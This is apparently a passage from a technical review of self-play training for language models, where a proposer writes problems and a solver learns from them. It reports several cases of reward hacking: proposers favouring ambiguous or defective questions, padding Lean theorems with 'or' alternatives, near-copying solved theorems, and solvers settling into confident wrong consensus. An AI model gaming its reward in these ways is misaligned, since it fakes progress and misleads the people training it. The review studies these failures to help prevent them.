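Selvendran and Zhang train their proposer against three frozen solvers without assuming that one is better. Two share the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already trained with R-Zero, but they differ in temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of their answers. The third is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each solver answers a question ten times, and its most common answer counts as its choice.

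The disagreement reward is the entropy of the three solvers' choices, a measure of how spread out they are, divided by log 3. It is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if they split two to one, and 1 if all three differ. The proposer earns half of this plus the smaller of p and 1 − p, minus a penalty for repetition, where p is the share of all 30 answers that match the most common one.

Solvers trained on the resulting questions averaged 45.69% on three competition mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.35% for R-Zero. Their score on GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, fell by 0.60 points. The R-Zero solver had completed only one round, and the new method added another round of proposer and solver training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. One round is also too few to show whether disagreement would prevent R-Zero's later decline.

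Rewarding disagreement can also favor ambiguous questions. If the two Qwen solvers always read a question one way and Llama always reads it the other way, the proposer earns 0.33 + 0.29, or 0.62. A sound question that all three solvers answer correctly in only half of their attempts earns 0.50.

During training, the average disagreement reward rose from 0.61 to 0.72, which Selvendran and Zhang interpret as progress towards the solvers' real limits. But unless many solvers timed out, an average of 0.72 requires about a third or more of the questions to have drawn three different choices, so even the two solvers with identical weights disagreed on those questions. The questions may have been very hard or unclear, and the reward doesn't distinguish between these cases.

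The gap in accuracy between a strong and a weak solver is more informative than a single solve rate. In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base on questions that a proposer model had written from textbook passages. GPT-5.4's lead was 5.0 points at the start of the proposer's training, 11.9 after 30 rounds and 13.6 after 90.

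A growing lead is a good sign, because more ambiguity or wrong labels would usually lower the strong model's score too. The initial lead of only 5 points suggests that many early questions were either easy for both models or defective. Both models' scores rose between rounds 30 and 90, so part of the lead's later growth may come from clearer questions and better labels rather than greater difficulty. The check is not fully independent, because Chen, Lu and colleagues scored both models against the proposer's own answers, which gives GPT-5.4 credit when it makes the same mistake as the proposer.

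Two questions based on the same lecture notes, about how ions cross a cell membrane, show what improved. The early version referred to an equation by number without giving it and asked which change would not increase the flow of ions. At least two of the options were correct, but the answer key named a different option. The later version wrote out the equation and had a correct key, but a careful reader could also defend another option, which said that the flow decreases "only slightly".

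### Rewarding what a question teaches

INFUSER rewards its proposer using an influence score instead of this gap. The score estimates whether training on a question would improve the solver on 800 science questions with verified answers. The solver never trains on these reference questions, and the proposer never sees them.

In each round, the solver first attempts the reference questions. From the results, Chen, Lu and colleagues calculate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the solver's weights would raise its score fastest. The proposer then writes questions and answers from textbook passages, and the solver attempts each question eight times. Those attempts determine how training on that question would change the solver's weights. The proposer's reward is

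cosine(direction that improves the reference score, direction the question would push the solver)

A positive value means training on the question should help, a value near zero means it should make no difference, and a negative value means it should do harm. A question about average speed with a wrong label could have a negative value if training on it made the solver worse at similar reference questions. A needlessly long calculation could have a value near zero even if the solver gets it right half the time.

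With INFUSER, Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 34.4% to 40.6% on general reasoning benchmarks, averaged over three runs, while R-Zero reached 37.1%. In mathematics and physics, it improved from 26.1% to 31.5% with INFUSER, compared with 28.5% for R-Zero and 30.3% for Absolute Zero. For the 4B model, Absolute Zero did slightly better than INFUSER in mathematics and physics.

The influence score soon dropped to just above zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the solver's progress, because more questions about a weakness stop helping once the solver has trained on it. When they froze the solver, the average score almost doubled as the proposer trained, which supports their explanation.

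INFUSER needs a fair number of trusted answers. With only 100 or 200 reference questions, the 4B model scored lower than with a frozen proposer, and with 800 it scored only 0.4 points higher. The 8B solver trained directly on the 800 questions scored 38.4% on 9,038 other questions from the same source, nearly matching INFUSER's 39.2%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the reference questions themselves, although INFUSER had a larger lead over direct training in general reasoning and coding.

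*CompassPlay* (2026) applies a similar idea to problems with an external verifier. Its proposer writes coding tasks, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The reward compares the gradient that would make the solver more likely to produce the verified solution to the new task with the gradient that would make it more likely to produce the known solutions to 32 mathematics problems. Since the new tasks' solutions are verified, the reward only has to estimate how useful the tasks are. The reward applies only to tasks that the solver gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

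The experiment replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward and left the rest of the loop unchanged. Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. The mathematics result varied by almost 3 points between runs, so that gain is uncertain. Calculating the gradients also slowed training. After 69 hours of processor time, the new reward led by only about 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

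A comparison run gave the proposer no reward of its own, though its weights still changed because it shared them with the solver. That run scored 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on mathematics, so Absolute Zero's difficulty reward helped with coding but didn't improve mathematics. This is only one run, but it suggests that even an accurate solve rate may be a poor guide to what transfers to another subject.

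A more direct approach is to train a copy of the solver on the new problems and see whether it improves. The SOAR system does this, but it takes a lot of compute. In a reimplementation for the *CompassPlay* paper, each step needed 16 training runs, and 256 problems received only two to four distinct reward values among them. The resulting solver did worse than CompassPlay's, though the reimplementation differed from the original in five ways and was run only once.

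A gradient reward creates its own incentive, which is to copy problems the solver has already solved. In a second experiment, the CompassPlay proposer wrote theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It based each new theorem on one the solver had already proved, and the reward compared the two proofs. After 75 rounds, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for the reward were near-copies of the originals, many with only the names changed. Every proof was valid and the gradients matched well, but the solver had little new to learn.

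Multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the original, cut copying to below 0.5%. The revised method proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems in 93 rounds as the difficulty reward did in 150, but after 150 rounds it was only 21 theorems ahead (2,031 to 2,010). Again, each method ran only once. Copying was not a problem in the coding version because its proposer never saw the reference problems.

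### Leaving the proposer untrained

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, keep the uncertainty score but stop training the proposer on it. In each round, a frozen model writes 2,000 questions and then suggests changes to them. The solver attempts each changed question, and the system calculates a score from how evenly the answers split, with a penalty for repetition. It accepts the change with probability

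min(1, exp((new score − old score)/β))

where β controls how strict the selection is. The system always accepts a change that raises the score. If β were 0.1, it would accept a change that lowered the score by 0.2 about 14% of the time. After up to five suggested changes per question, the solver's vote supplies the labels and the solver trains on them.

This rule comes from the usual objective for training a proposer, which is to maximise its reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each question by exp(score/β). Deng and colleagues try to sample from that distribution directly instead of training a model to produce it. Their sampling is approximate because the exact method requires probabilities that are impractical to calculate.

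After three rounds, the Qwen3-4B solver averaged 47.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.9% for R-Zero. The 8B solver reached 53.6%, compared with 52.9%. Training took 52% to 61% less time across three models. Replacing the frozen proposer with Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the 4B average to 49.6%, but nearly all of that gain came from four more correct answers on AIME 2024, a 30-question test.

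A simpler version without the suggested changes scored 45.7% with the 4B model, almost the same as R-Zero. Training the proposer helped R-Zero very little in this comparison, whereas Huang and colleagues found a clear benefit. The suggested changes added 1.9 points and raised the share of questions with acceptable agreement from 51% to 69%. The rise in that share is probably overstated, because it relies on the same answers that the system used to select the questions.

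Some of the accepted changes clearly made the questions harder. One turned a routine remainder calculation into a search for the smallest power with a certain property, which requires an extra argument. But the score is based on a solve rate, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty may come from ambiguous or ill-posed tasks. A change that gives a question a second possible reading can raise the score just as much. The solver would then train on the defective question, but the next round would start with new questions from the same frozen model.

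## How the range of problems narrows

A frontier reward scores each question separately, so a proposer can get a high reward for every question in a batch while the solver learns very little from the batch as a whole. This can happen even when every grade is correct, as with the hypothetical proposer that sets only long multiplication. The same kind of reward can also produce collusion, so a loop can have both problems at once.

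The range of problems can go wrong in three ways. The wording can repeat, which a count of shared words will detect. The problems can also test the same skill in different words. The same two equations solve "A farm has 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs; how many are rabbits?" and "A car park holds 20 motorcycles and cars with 56 wheels; how many are cars?" (the answer to both is 8). Finally, the problems can drift away from the ones people want solved, even if both wording and skill vary. A measure of variety can't detect this, because whether the problems have drifted depends on what the training is for.

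### Why one form of question takes over

Let π(q) be the probability that the proposer writes question q, and r(q) the reward for it. The training objective is to maximise the average reward, which is the sum of π(q)r(q) over all questions. If r(q) doesn't depend on what else the proposer writes, the sum is largest when all the probability goes to the question with the highest reward.

A penalty for moving away from the original model slows this down. Suppose a template starts as 5% of the output and scores 0.8 per question, everything else scores 0.5, and β is 0.1. The template then grows to 51% of the output under the exp(score/β) rule from the previous section.

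The proposer's favoured template changes over time because the reward depends on the current solver. Once the solver answers a template's problems consistently, that template stops earning reward and the proposer moves to another. If the solver later gets worse at the old template, that template earns reward again.

R-Zero's repetition penalty limits this concentration but doesn't remove it. The penalty for a question is its cluster's share of the batch, so a template that scores 0.4 more than the alternatives remains the better choice until it fills about 40% of the batch. The penalty also ignores earlier batches, so a proposer that wrote the same 128 dissimilar questions every time would lose only 1/128 per question. And because the penalty compares words, it would probably count the farm and car park problems as different.

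In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) measured the concentration by sorting generated questions into 128 clusters of related mathematics problems. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters and R-Zero's into 65. The ten largest clusters held 61% of the untrained model's questions and 80% of R-Zero's. One cluster had 951 questions, almost two-fifths of the total.

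Nearly all the questions in that cluster were about when one polynomial divides another. One of Mishra's examples is to find the smallest n that makes xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + 1 divisible by x² + x + 1, which is trivial because the two are identical when n is 2. Another is to find when xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1, which never happens. The template therefore produced defective questions as well as repetitive ones.

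*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition across rounds. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share of new questions that GPT-4o labelled equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%, even as the penalty for repetition within each batch fell. Some of this increase would occur anyway, because a close match becomes easier to find as the store of earlier questions grows.

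The narrowing can start very early. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that most of it happened between the first and second rounds of R-Zero. The 8-billion-parameter solver's average agreement with itself on new questions rose from 0.71 to 0.92, so most of the questions had become too easy. Word overlap hardly changed, so anyone monitoring only that would have missed the problem.

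### Self-Guided Self-Play

The clearest evidence that a sound verifier doesn't prevent drift comes from formal mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover for about 200 rounds, much longer than most self-play experiments. They wanted it to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, from school to undergraduate level. This set excluded theorems that other provers could easily prove and many that appeared to be false.

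The system, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with three copies of the same model: a proposer, a solver and a guide. In each round, the proposer reads each target the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler theorem that might help with it. The solver attempts every target and every proposed theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems it proves more than half the time.

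The guide is a judge of problems, not of answers. Its weights stay frozen during self-play, after a short period of training on 2,048 examples that taught it the output format. It rates each proposed theorem for relevance to the target (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and redundant premises (0 or 1). Its score is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

but a complexity of 3 or 4 sets the score to zero. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. A theorem earns nothing if every attempt fails or if its solve rate is in the top 30% of the batch.

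Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives the theorem 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no redundant premises. The guide's score is 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5, before the system rescales rewards within the batch. If the conclusion were a string of unrelated alternatives, the reward would be zero.

The formula is much more lenient about irrelevance. A clear theorem unrelated to the target can get 1 for relevance and still score 4 out of 8. Relevance therefore probably depends more on showing the proposer the target than on the guide.

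When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer eventually began writing long conclusions made of alternatives, such as "A or B or C". Over 80% of its conclusions came to contain an "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their average length grew to nearly ten times the targets' average. With the guide, both measures stayed close to the targets'.

A proposer can easily lower the solve rate by adding alternatives to a problem. Suppose only one of five alternatives is provable, and the solver picks one at random to work on. Even if it can always prove the right one, it succeeds only a fifth of the time, and the proposer earns a difficulty reward of 0.8. Lean grades every proof correctly, but the solver mostly practises searching through a list.

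The version without the guide gave the solver many more provable theorems to train on, but they helped less with the targets. The number of verified problems is therefore a poor measure of progress.

### What each part contributed

Bailey and colleagues compared four versions of the system with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Guide | Proposer trains | Result |
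|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than no guide, better than targets alone |
| No target | No | No | Yes | No better than targets alone |

The ceiling is an estimate of the share of targets the system would prove if training continued indefinitely. It comes from fitting this curve to the share proved so far:

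R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of outputs the model has generated, R₀ is the initial share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the midpoint of the curve, and B controls how quickly the curve approaches the ceiling.

The two fitted ceilings differ by only 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. This variation reflects only the fitting, and a second training run might differ by more. The full system was ahead at every point during training, which is better evidence for the guide than the extrapolation.

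The full system's ceiling was 7% above that of training on the targets alone. Most of that gain came from showing the proposer a target, and a smaller part came from the guide. The no-guide and no-target versions differ only in whether the proposer sees a target, and without one the extra problems gave no benefit.

Freezing the proposer avoided the strings of alternatives, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write, and the supply of useful problems shrank. Training the proposer on the solve rate alone worked better, despite its later decline. This conflicts somewhat with the results for Direct Self-Evolving Optimization in the previous section, where a frozen proposer did at least as well as R-Zero's trained one. Those runs lasted only three rounds, which may not be long enough for a solver to master the problems a fixed proposer can write.

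People also supplied more of the guidance than the name "self-guidance" suggests. Bailey and colleagues read the problems generated in a long test run and changed the guide's prompt to penalise the flaws they found. The final prompt tells the guide to mark down conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses, so it is unsurprising that the guide reduced them. A simple rule that rejected long strings of alternatives might have worked about as well, but none of the ablations tests this. The experiment shows that a frozen model can apply a rubric that people have refined, but it is weaker evidence that the model can judge for itself which problems are useful.

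The 7B model eventually proved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the 7B model had trained on those same theorems and generated 6.3 million outputs, or about 1,900 per target. Self-Guided Self-Play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. But those targets were selected after the ordinary run had failed on them, and that run was only about half as long. A second ordinary run would probably have proved a few of them too.

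Bailey and colleagues also found that as the solver got closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the theorems written for that target. One would expect this if the theorems were useful stepping stones, but also if the solver were simply improving at everything.

### When the solver becomes too predictable

A proposer can lose its training signal because of changes in the solver. Reinforcement learning often lowers a solver's entropy (the variety of its outputs) because the solver increasingly repeats what has earned reward.

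Bailey and colleagues tested this by training the solver with CISPO, a method that, like GRPO, compares the answers within a group. The solver's entropy collapsed, so its eight attempts at a theorem became nearly identical. Where it might once have proved a theorem in three of eight attempts, it now tended to succeed in all eight or none. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the estimated ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

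Bailey and colleagues' usual method avoids this partly by ignoring problems that the solver already proves more than half the time, so training doesn't keep reinforcing the same successful proofs. The new problems also seemed to keep the solver's entropy stable. They suggest that CISPO might still work with an added reward for varied outputs or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The same thing should happen in R-Zero, where the proposer gets no reward for a question if all of the solver's answers agree. The proposer would then have to look for the few questions, some of them ambiguous, on which the solver's answers still vary.

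### Rewarding variety across rounds

Mishra's system, Prism, gives the proposer a larger reward for questions from neglected topics. Its 128 clusters come from about 12,500 problems in the training portion of the MATH benchmark. A small model converts each problem into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related problems end up close together. Prism assigns every new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count, n_c, of recent questions in each cluster. The reward is

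g(p) × (1 + 5 exp(−n_c / average count))

where g(p) measures difficulty. It is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and it is zero when fewer than 50% or more than 90% agree.

A question of ideal difficulty earns a reward of 1.25 if its cluster has three times the average count, and 5.5 if its cluster has a tenth of the average. In the smaller cluster, even a question with only 50% agreement would earn about 2.1, which is more than the ideal question earns in the larger one. Prism carries the counts over between rounds, so returning to an old topic doesn't restore its full reward.

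With this reward, the questions covered 107 clusters, and the share in the ten largest clusters fell to 42%. Mishra acknowledges that this is partly to be expected, because variety was measured with the same clusters that determine the reward. A different embedding might show less improvement.

The benefit to the solver is less certain. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, accuracy rose from 79.60% for R-Zero to 81.02%, a difference of about seven problems. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under matching conditions, but five of the seven benchmark scores match the ones Li and colleagues list for R-Zero to two decimal places. Mishra's R-Zero scores may therefore come from the original paper.

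Prism also has a higher agreement target than R-Zero (75% versus 50%), and labels are usually more reliable when agreement is higher. Some of the gain may come from better labels instead of wider coverage, and Mishra's ablations don't separate the two effects.

R-Diverse compares skills more directly. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function, replacing objects such as apples with variables, and a second model turns the function into an embedding. The farm and car-park questions should produce nearly the same function. The system stores the embeddings of questions from earlier rounds and deducts

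½ max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

from the proposer's reward for a new one. The highest similarity catches a near-copy of one old question, and the average catches a return to a crowded area. If a question has a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35, it loses 0.25. That is half of the largest difficulty reward available in R-Diverse.

Five rounds of R-Diverse raised the 4B solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks to 52.6%, while under R-Zero the average fell from 49.1% after three rounds to 42.9% after five. R-Diverse scored 49.6% without the memory and 50.5% without the comparison of skills, so either change alone seems to prevent most of R-Zero's decline.

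R-Diverse's gains suggest that wrong labels are not the only reason R-Zero declines, since R-Diverse still labels questions by majority vote and greater variety helped substantially anyway. However, R-Diverse also fills 30% of each training set with questions from earlier rounds, and R-Zero's labels were more accurate in early rounds. Removing these old questions lowered performance by 1.4 points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, but losing the more accurate labels could also explain some of it.

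Translating questions into code has limits too. A simple program that tries every possibility can solve many counting problems, even if a person would solve them with quite different arguments, so R-Diverse could penalise questions that exercise different skills. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit subjects that are hard to express as code.

### Blocking words at random

Vocabulary dropout works without measuring similarity. Before each batch, Dineen and colleagues remove a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary, except those needed for formatting. With 25% removed, a fixed phrase of 12 ordinary tokens remains fully available in only about 3% of batches. The proposer can still express the same idea in other words, but it can't rely on one exact template.

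After five rounds, removing 25% of the vocabulary raised the 8B solver's average score from 39.4% to 43.8%. More than four-fifths of this gain came from three small competition tests. For the 4B model, removing 15% raised the average only from 38.3% to 39.3%, and removing 25% lowered it to 36.5%. A smaller model may be less able to find good alternatives when many words are missing.

Greater variety in the questions may not explain all of the gain. Dineen and colleagues also tried two methods that keep the proposer's outputs from becoming too predictable. These methods changed features such as question length by less than 2%, yet they produced about half of dropout's improvement for the 8B model.

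A further test suggests that dropout produced better questions. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from several 8B runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini reproduced, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The model trained on the dropout questions averaged 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on questions from ordinary R-Zero. Part of this difference may be due to the dropout set's larger size, since dropout also produced more questions with correct answers.

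Variety did not make the answers more reliable. The solver in this experiment trained on the proposer's own answers, and their accuracy fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last, with or without dropout. Among the 8B proposer's final questions of suitable difficulty, GPT-4.1-mini judged 325 of 1,408 answers correct (23%) with dropout and 163 of 510 (32%) without it, so the number of correct answers was higher with dropout but the share was lower.

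Those figures depend on a fairly weak checker, but they suggest that narrowing and wrong labels are separate problems. A more varied set of questions can help a solver even if most of the labels are wrong, but it can also expose the solver to a wider range of errors.

### When new theorems lead somewhere

Chen and Li studied mathematically when writing new theorems expands what a prover can prove, in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026). They represent theorems as points on a graph. Two theorems are neighbours only if the success rates of every prover of the kind under study differ by at most p/2 between them, where p is the success rate that counts as knowing a theorem.

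In each round, the prover trains until it can prove at least a fraction 1 − ε of its training theorems. The proposer then moves from each theorem to a random neighbour. A prover that can prove a theorem will prove its neighbour with probability at least p/2, so a moderate number of attempts should produce a proof. Once a verifier accepts the proof, the neighbour can join the next training set.

The result depends on how well connected the graph is. Chen and Li count the links from each theorem and add them up over a group of theorems. They assume that, for every finite group, the links leading out of it make up at least 1/κ of this total. Under some further assumptions, the number of theorems the prover knows after t rounds is then at least a constant multiplied by

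((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

If κ is 2 and ε is 0.05, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round. If ε is more than 0.125, the bound shrinks and guarantees nothing. So a loop needs both a well-connected set of theorems and a prover that reliably learns what it trains on.

Real mathematics may contain dense clusters of theorems with few links between them. Suppose each theorem has 99 neighbours in its own cluster and three in other clusters. A proposer that moves to a random neighbour each time has a 3 in 102 chance of leaving the cluster, so it will write about 34 theorems on average before it leaves. The polynomial-divisibility template in R-Zero resembles such a cluster because it has endless close variants, few of which lead to other subjects.

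Chen and Li's remedy is to choose neighbours that lead to different parts of the graph. They measure the diversity of a set of theorems by taking a few random steps from it and seeing where they end up:

diversity = 1 / Σ (q(x)² / π(x))

Here q(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x after those steps, and π(x) is the probability of being there after a very long random walk. If two equal clusters have hardly any links between them, a set drawn evenly from one cluster has a diversity of about 0.5, and a set drawn evenly from both has the maximum diversity of 1. In the example with 99 neighbours inside the cluster and three outside, a proposer that maximises this measure would leave the cluster roughly three-quarters of the time.

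This account explains why the number of theorems proved is a weak goal. As Chen and Li point out, a prover could learn infinitely many arithmetic facts without learning a new idea. But their results concern idealised graphs. Nobody has a list of neighbours for real theorems, and it is unclear whether a small change to a theorem leaves every prover's success rate nearly unchanged.

The guarantee also requires a verified proof for every theorem in the training set, so it doesn't apply to R-Zero, whose labels come from votes. The diversity measure treats all directions as equally worthwhile and therefore can't prevent drift away from a particular set of targets.

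### Ties to outside problems

Several systems limit drift by anchoring the proposer to material from outside the loop. Self-Guided Self-Play uses unproved theorems, and Prism uses the topics in the MATH training set, so Prism isn't strictly free of outside data, as Mishra acknowledges. Other systems write questions from documents.

R-Few, a variant of R-Zero, shows the proposer a small pool of human-labelled examples. According to Mishra, this delays the plateau but biases the questions towards the topics people chose. In Mishra's comparison, R-Few averages 49.1% over seven mathematics benchmarks with its larger pool of examples and 48.6% with a smaller one, while R-Zero averages 49.9%. The scores come from different experiments, so they don't show that the examples did harm, but they show no benefit either.

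Bailey and colleagues list *GASP* and *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* among the systems for programming that base generated problems on real data. They also list *GASP* among the methods that reward the proposer based only on the solver's success rate. If that is right, *GASP* resembles Self-Guided Self-Play without the guide. In that setup, outside problems kept the proposer roughly on topic but didn't stop its theorems from becoming needlessly complicated. A real problem in the prompt gives the proposer a subject, but the reward still determines which form of question scores highest.

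An anchor may exclude useful problems. The best route to a theorem sometimes goes through a different branch of mathematics, and a guide could score that step as irrelevant. Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because different kinds of stepping stones will help as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on which problems were followed by progress on the targets. This would make the guide more flexible, but it could also let the proposer and guide adapt to the same mistakes.

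Anchors differ in how much they restrict the proposer. An unproved theorem sets a goal without showing how to reach it, so it probably restricts novelty less than worked examples, which a proposer can imitate. But the set of targets is fixed, and Self-Guided Self-Play writes new theorems only for targets the solver hasn't proved. As the solver succeeds, fewer targets remain, and those may be too hard to guide the proposer usefully.

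For most purposes, anchors seem worth some loss of novelty. Without a target, the proposer in Bailey and colleagues' experiment wrote many difficult, provable theorems that didn't help at all with the ones the researchers cared about. But the comparison counts only theorems chosen in advance, which favours anchors. If a proposer invented a valuable kind of problem that the MATH training set lacks, Prism would assign it to the nearest existing cluster. If that cluster were already crowded, the new problem would receive a smaller reward than a routine question on a neglected topic.

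## Checking problems before they enter training

Most of the remedies in the last two sections changed the proposer's reward. This discourages the proposer from writing bad problems, but the solver may still train on those already written. An admission check can reject those problems before they enter training.

With GRPO, rejecting a problem has nearly the same effect on the solver as giving every attempt at it the same reward, because the solver learns nothing from the problem in either case. But the reward comes from comparing an answer with a reference, while a check can cover the problem and the reference themselves. Suppose a program prints a set of words in an order that changes each time it runs. If the reference is the order from one run, the reward is arbitrary, however careful the comparison. Running the program again may reveal that the order changes.

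R-Zero filters new problems by a solver's votes, and Multi-Agent Evolve filters them by a judge's quality score. The checks in this section mostly run programs or prove properties of them instead.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues train one model to write and solve tasks about Python programs. To create a task, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. Because the answer comes from Python, the model can misunderstand its own program without creating a wrong label.

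In an invented example, the program counts the different words in a list, the input is "red, blue, red" and the output is 2. The system can set three kinds of task with such a program:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the solver's input, so "cat, dog" would earn the reward too.
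- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests it on further inputs that the solver hasn't seen.

A program enters the pool only if it runs without an error, returns something, uses no banned packages, and gives the same output twice. Zhao and colleagues run each program only twice to save computation. A program that returns either of two outputs with equal probability would pass this check half the time, but would pass only about 6% of the time with five runs.

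The checks don't constrain the description in induction tasks. Python still grades the solver's program correctly, but a misleading description would lower the solve rate and so could raise the proposer's reward.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. People supplied only one program, which returns its input unchanged. These gains show that the whole system can work, but they don't measure how much the admission check contributed.

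### Seven versions of one loop

*Survive or Collapse* varies the check and the rewards separately. For up to 700 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model proposes Python programs and predicts their outputs. The strict check admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. With the check off, anything the system can parse enters the pool.

The solver earns reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer claimed. Running each pairing with or without the check gives eight combinations. The researchers ran seven, leaving out the one that combines the check with a proposer graded on its own claims and a solver graded on real outputs.

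They also ran all seven in a small artificial language with 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and "greater than". Each expression takes two integers and returns one integer, always the same one for the same inputs. The model had not seen the language in its original training. The table shows final accuracy in both settings.

| Admission check | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
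|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

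Every Python run with the check improved, and every run without it finished far below the untrained model. The unchecked runs also collapsed on two other tests, finding inputs and writing code. The researchers report only one run of each configuration, so chance could easily explain the smaller differences among the checked runs, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0.67 and 0.007.

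The unchecked solvers collapsed in two ways. Those rewarded for self-agreement settled on shared answers, right or wrong. Once all 16 attempts at a task agree, nothing pushes the solver towards a different answer. In both of these Python runs, the intrinsic-grounded gap (average agreement reward minus accuracy) reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver almost always agreed with itself and was almost never right. The same kind of solver also got worse in the small language, so this collapse doesn't require ambiguous programs.

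A solver rewarded for matching a program's real output gains nothing by agreeing with the proposer on a wrong answer. In Python, however, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects. The recorded output was only one of several possible ones, so the reward became mostly noise. Such programs also raise the proposer's reward, because the solver often fails to match the recorded output.

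This second kind of collapse can't happen in the small language, where every expression that runs has exactly one output. The two unchecked solvers graded on real outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy of 0.53. With only 150 test expressions, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the gains of 7 to 10 points with the check are less certain than the large falls without it.

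The researchers conclude that a strict check keeps training stable under any of the rewards they tried, and that no reward does so without one. The small language complicates the second claim, because a solver graded on real outputs remained stable there without a separate filter. They reply that the language itself acts as the filter. That seems right, but it suggests a narrower conclusion, that a reward based on execution needs tasks with one definite answer. An admission check is one way to get them.

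### When the proposer has access to the truth

Two of the Python runs rewarded the solver for self-agreement and had no admission check. The run that graded the proposer against real outputs collapsed into false consensus in fewer steps than the one that used the proposer's own claims. The researchers call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They think a proposer with accurate feedback writes cleaner, better-structured programs, and that these make it easiest for every attempt to agree on an answer.

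The proposer's incentives are another possible explanation. When all of the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer, a proposer graded against real outputs gets full reward. One graded against its own claimed output gets nothing if that claim contains the same mistake, which is quite likely when one model plays both roles. Accurate feedback therefore rewards the proposer more reliably for finding the solver's confident errors.

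The evidence for the paradox is weak because it rests on a difference in speed between two single runs that reached the same outcome. In the small language, the proposer with accurate feedback produced the better solver, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The researchers' explanation also fits poorly with their claim elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The experiment does establish that giving the proposer accurate feedback doesn't protect a solver whose own reward doesn't depend on correctness.

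### A check that leaks

The researchers then tested how strict the check needs to be by admitting a fixed share of the programs that failed it. In these runs, they rewarded the solver for self-agreement and set the proposer's reference to its own claimed output.

With no leakage, the gap between reward and accuracy during training was 0.16. When 5% of failing programs got through, the gap rose to 0.44, but accuracy on the output-prediction test barely fell, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage, but only 0.004 at 40%.

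The damage looked smaller on a broader validation score, which includes easier and less closely related tasks. This score started at 0.313 and rose to 0.619 in the run without leakage, but reached only 0.329 at 40% leakage, a loss of about 95% of the gain. The researchers describe the broader score as robust for longer because it fell below its starting value only at 70% leakage. The failure is easy to miss mainly when the score is compared with the untrained model's and no run without leakage is available.

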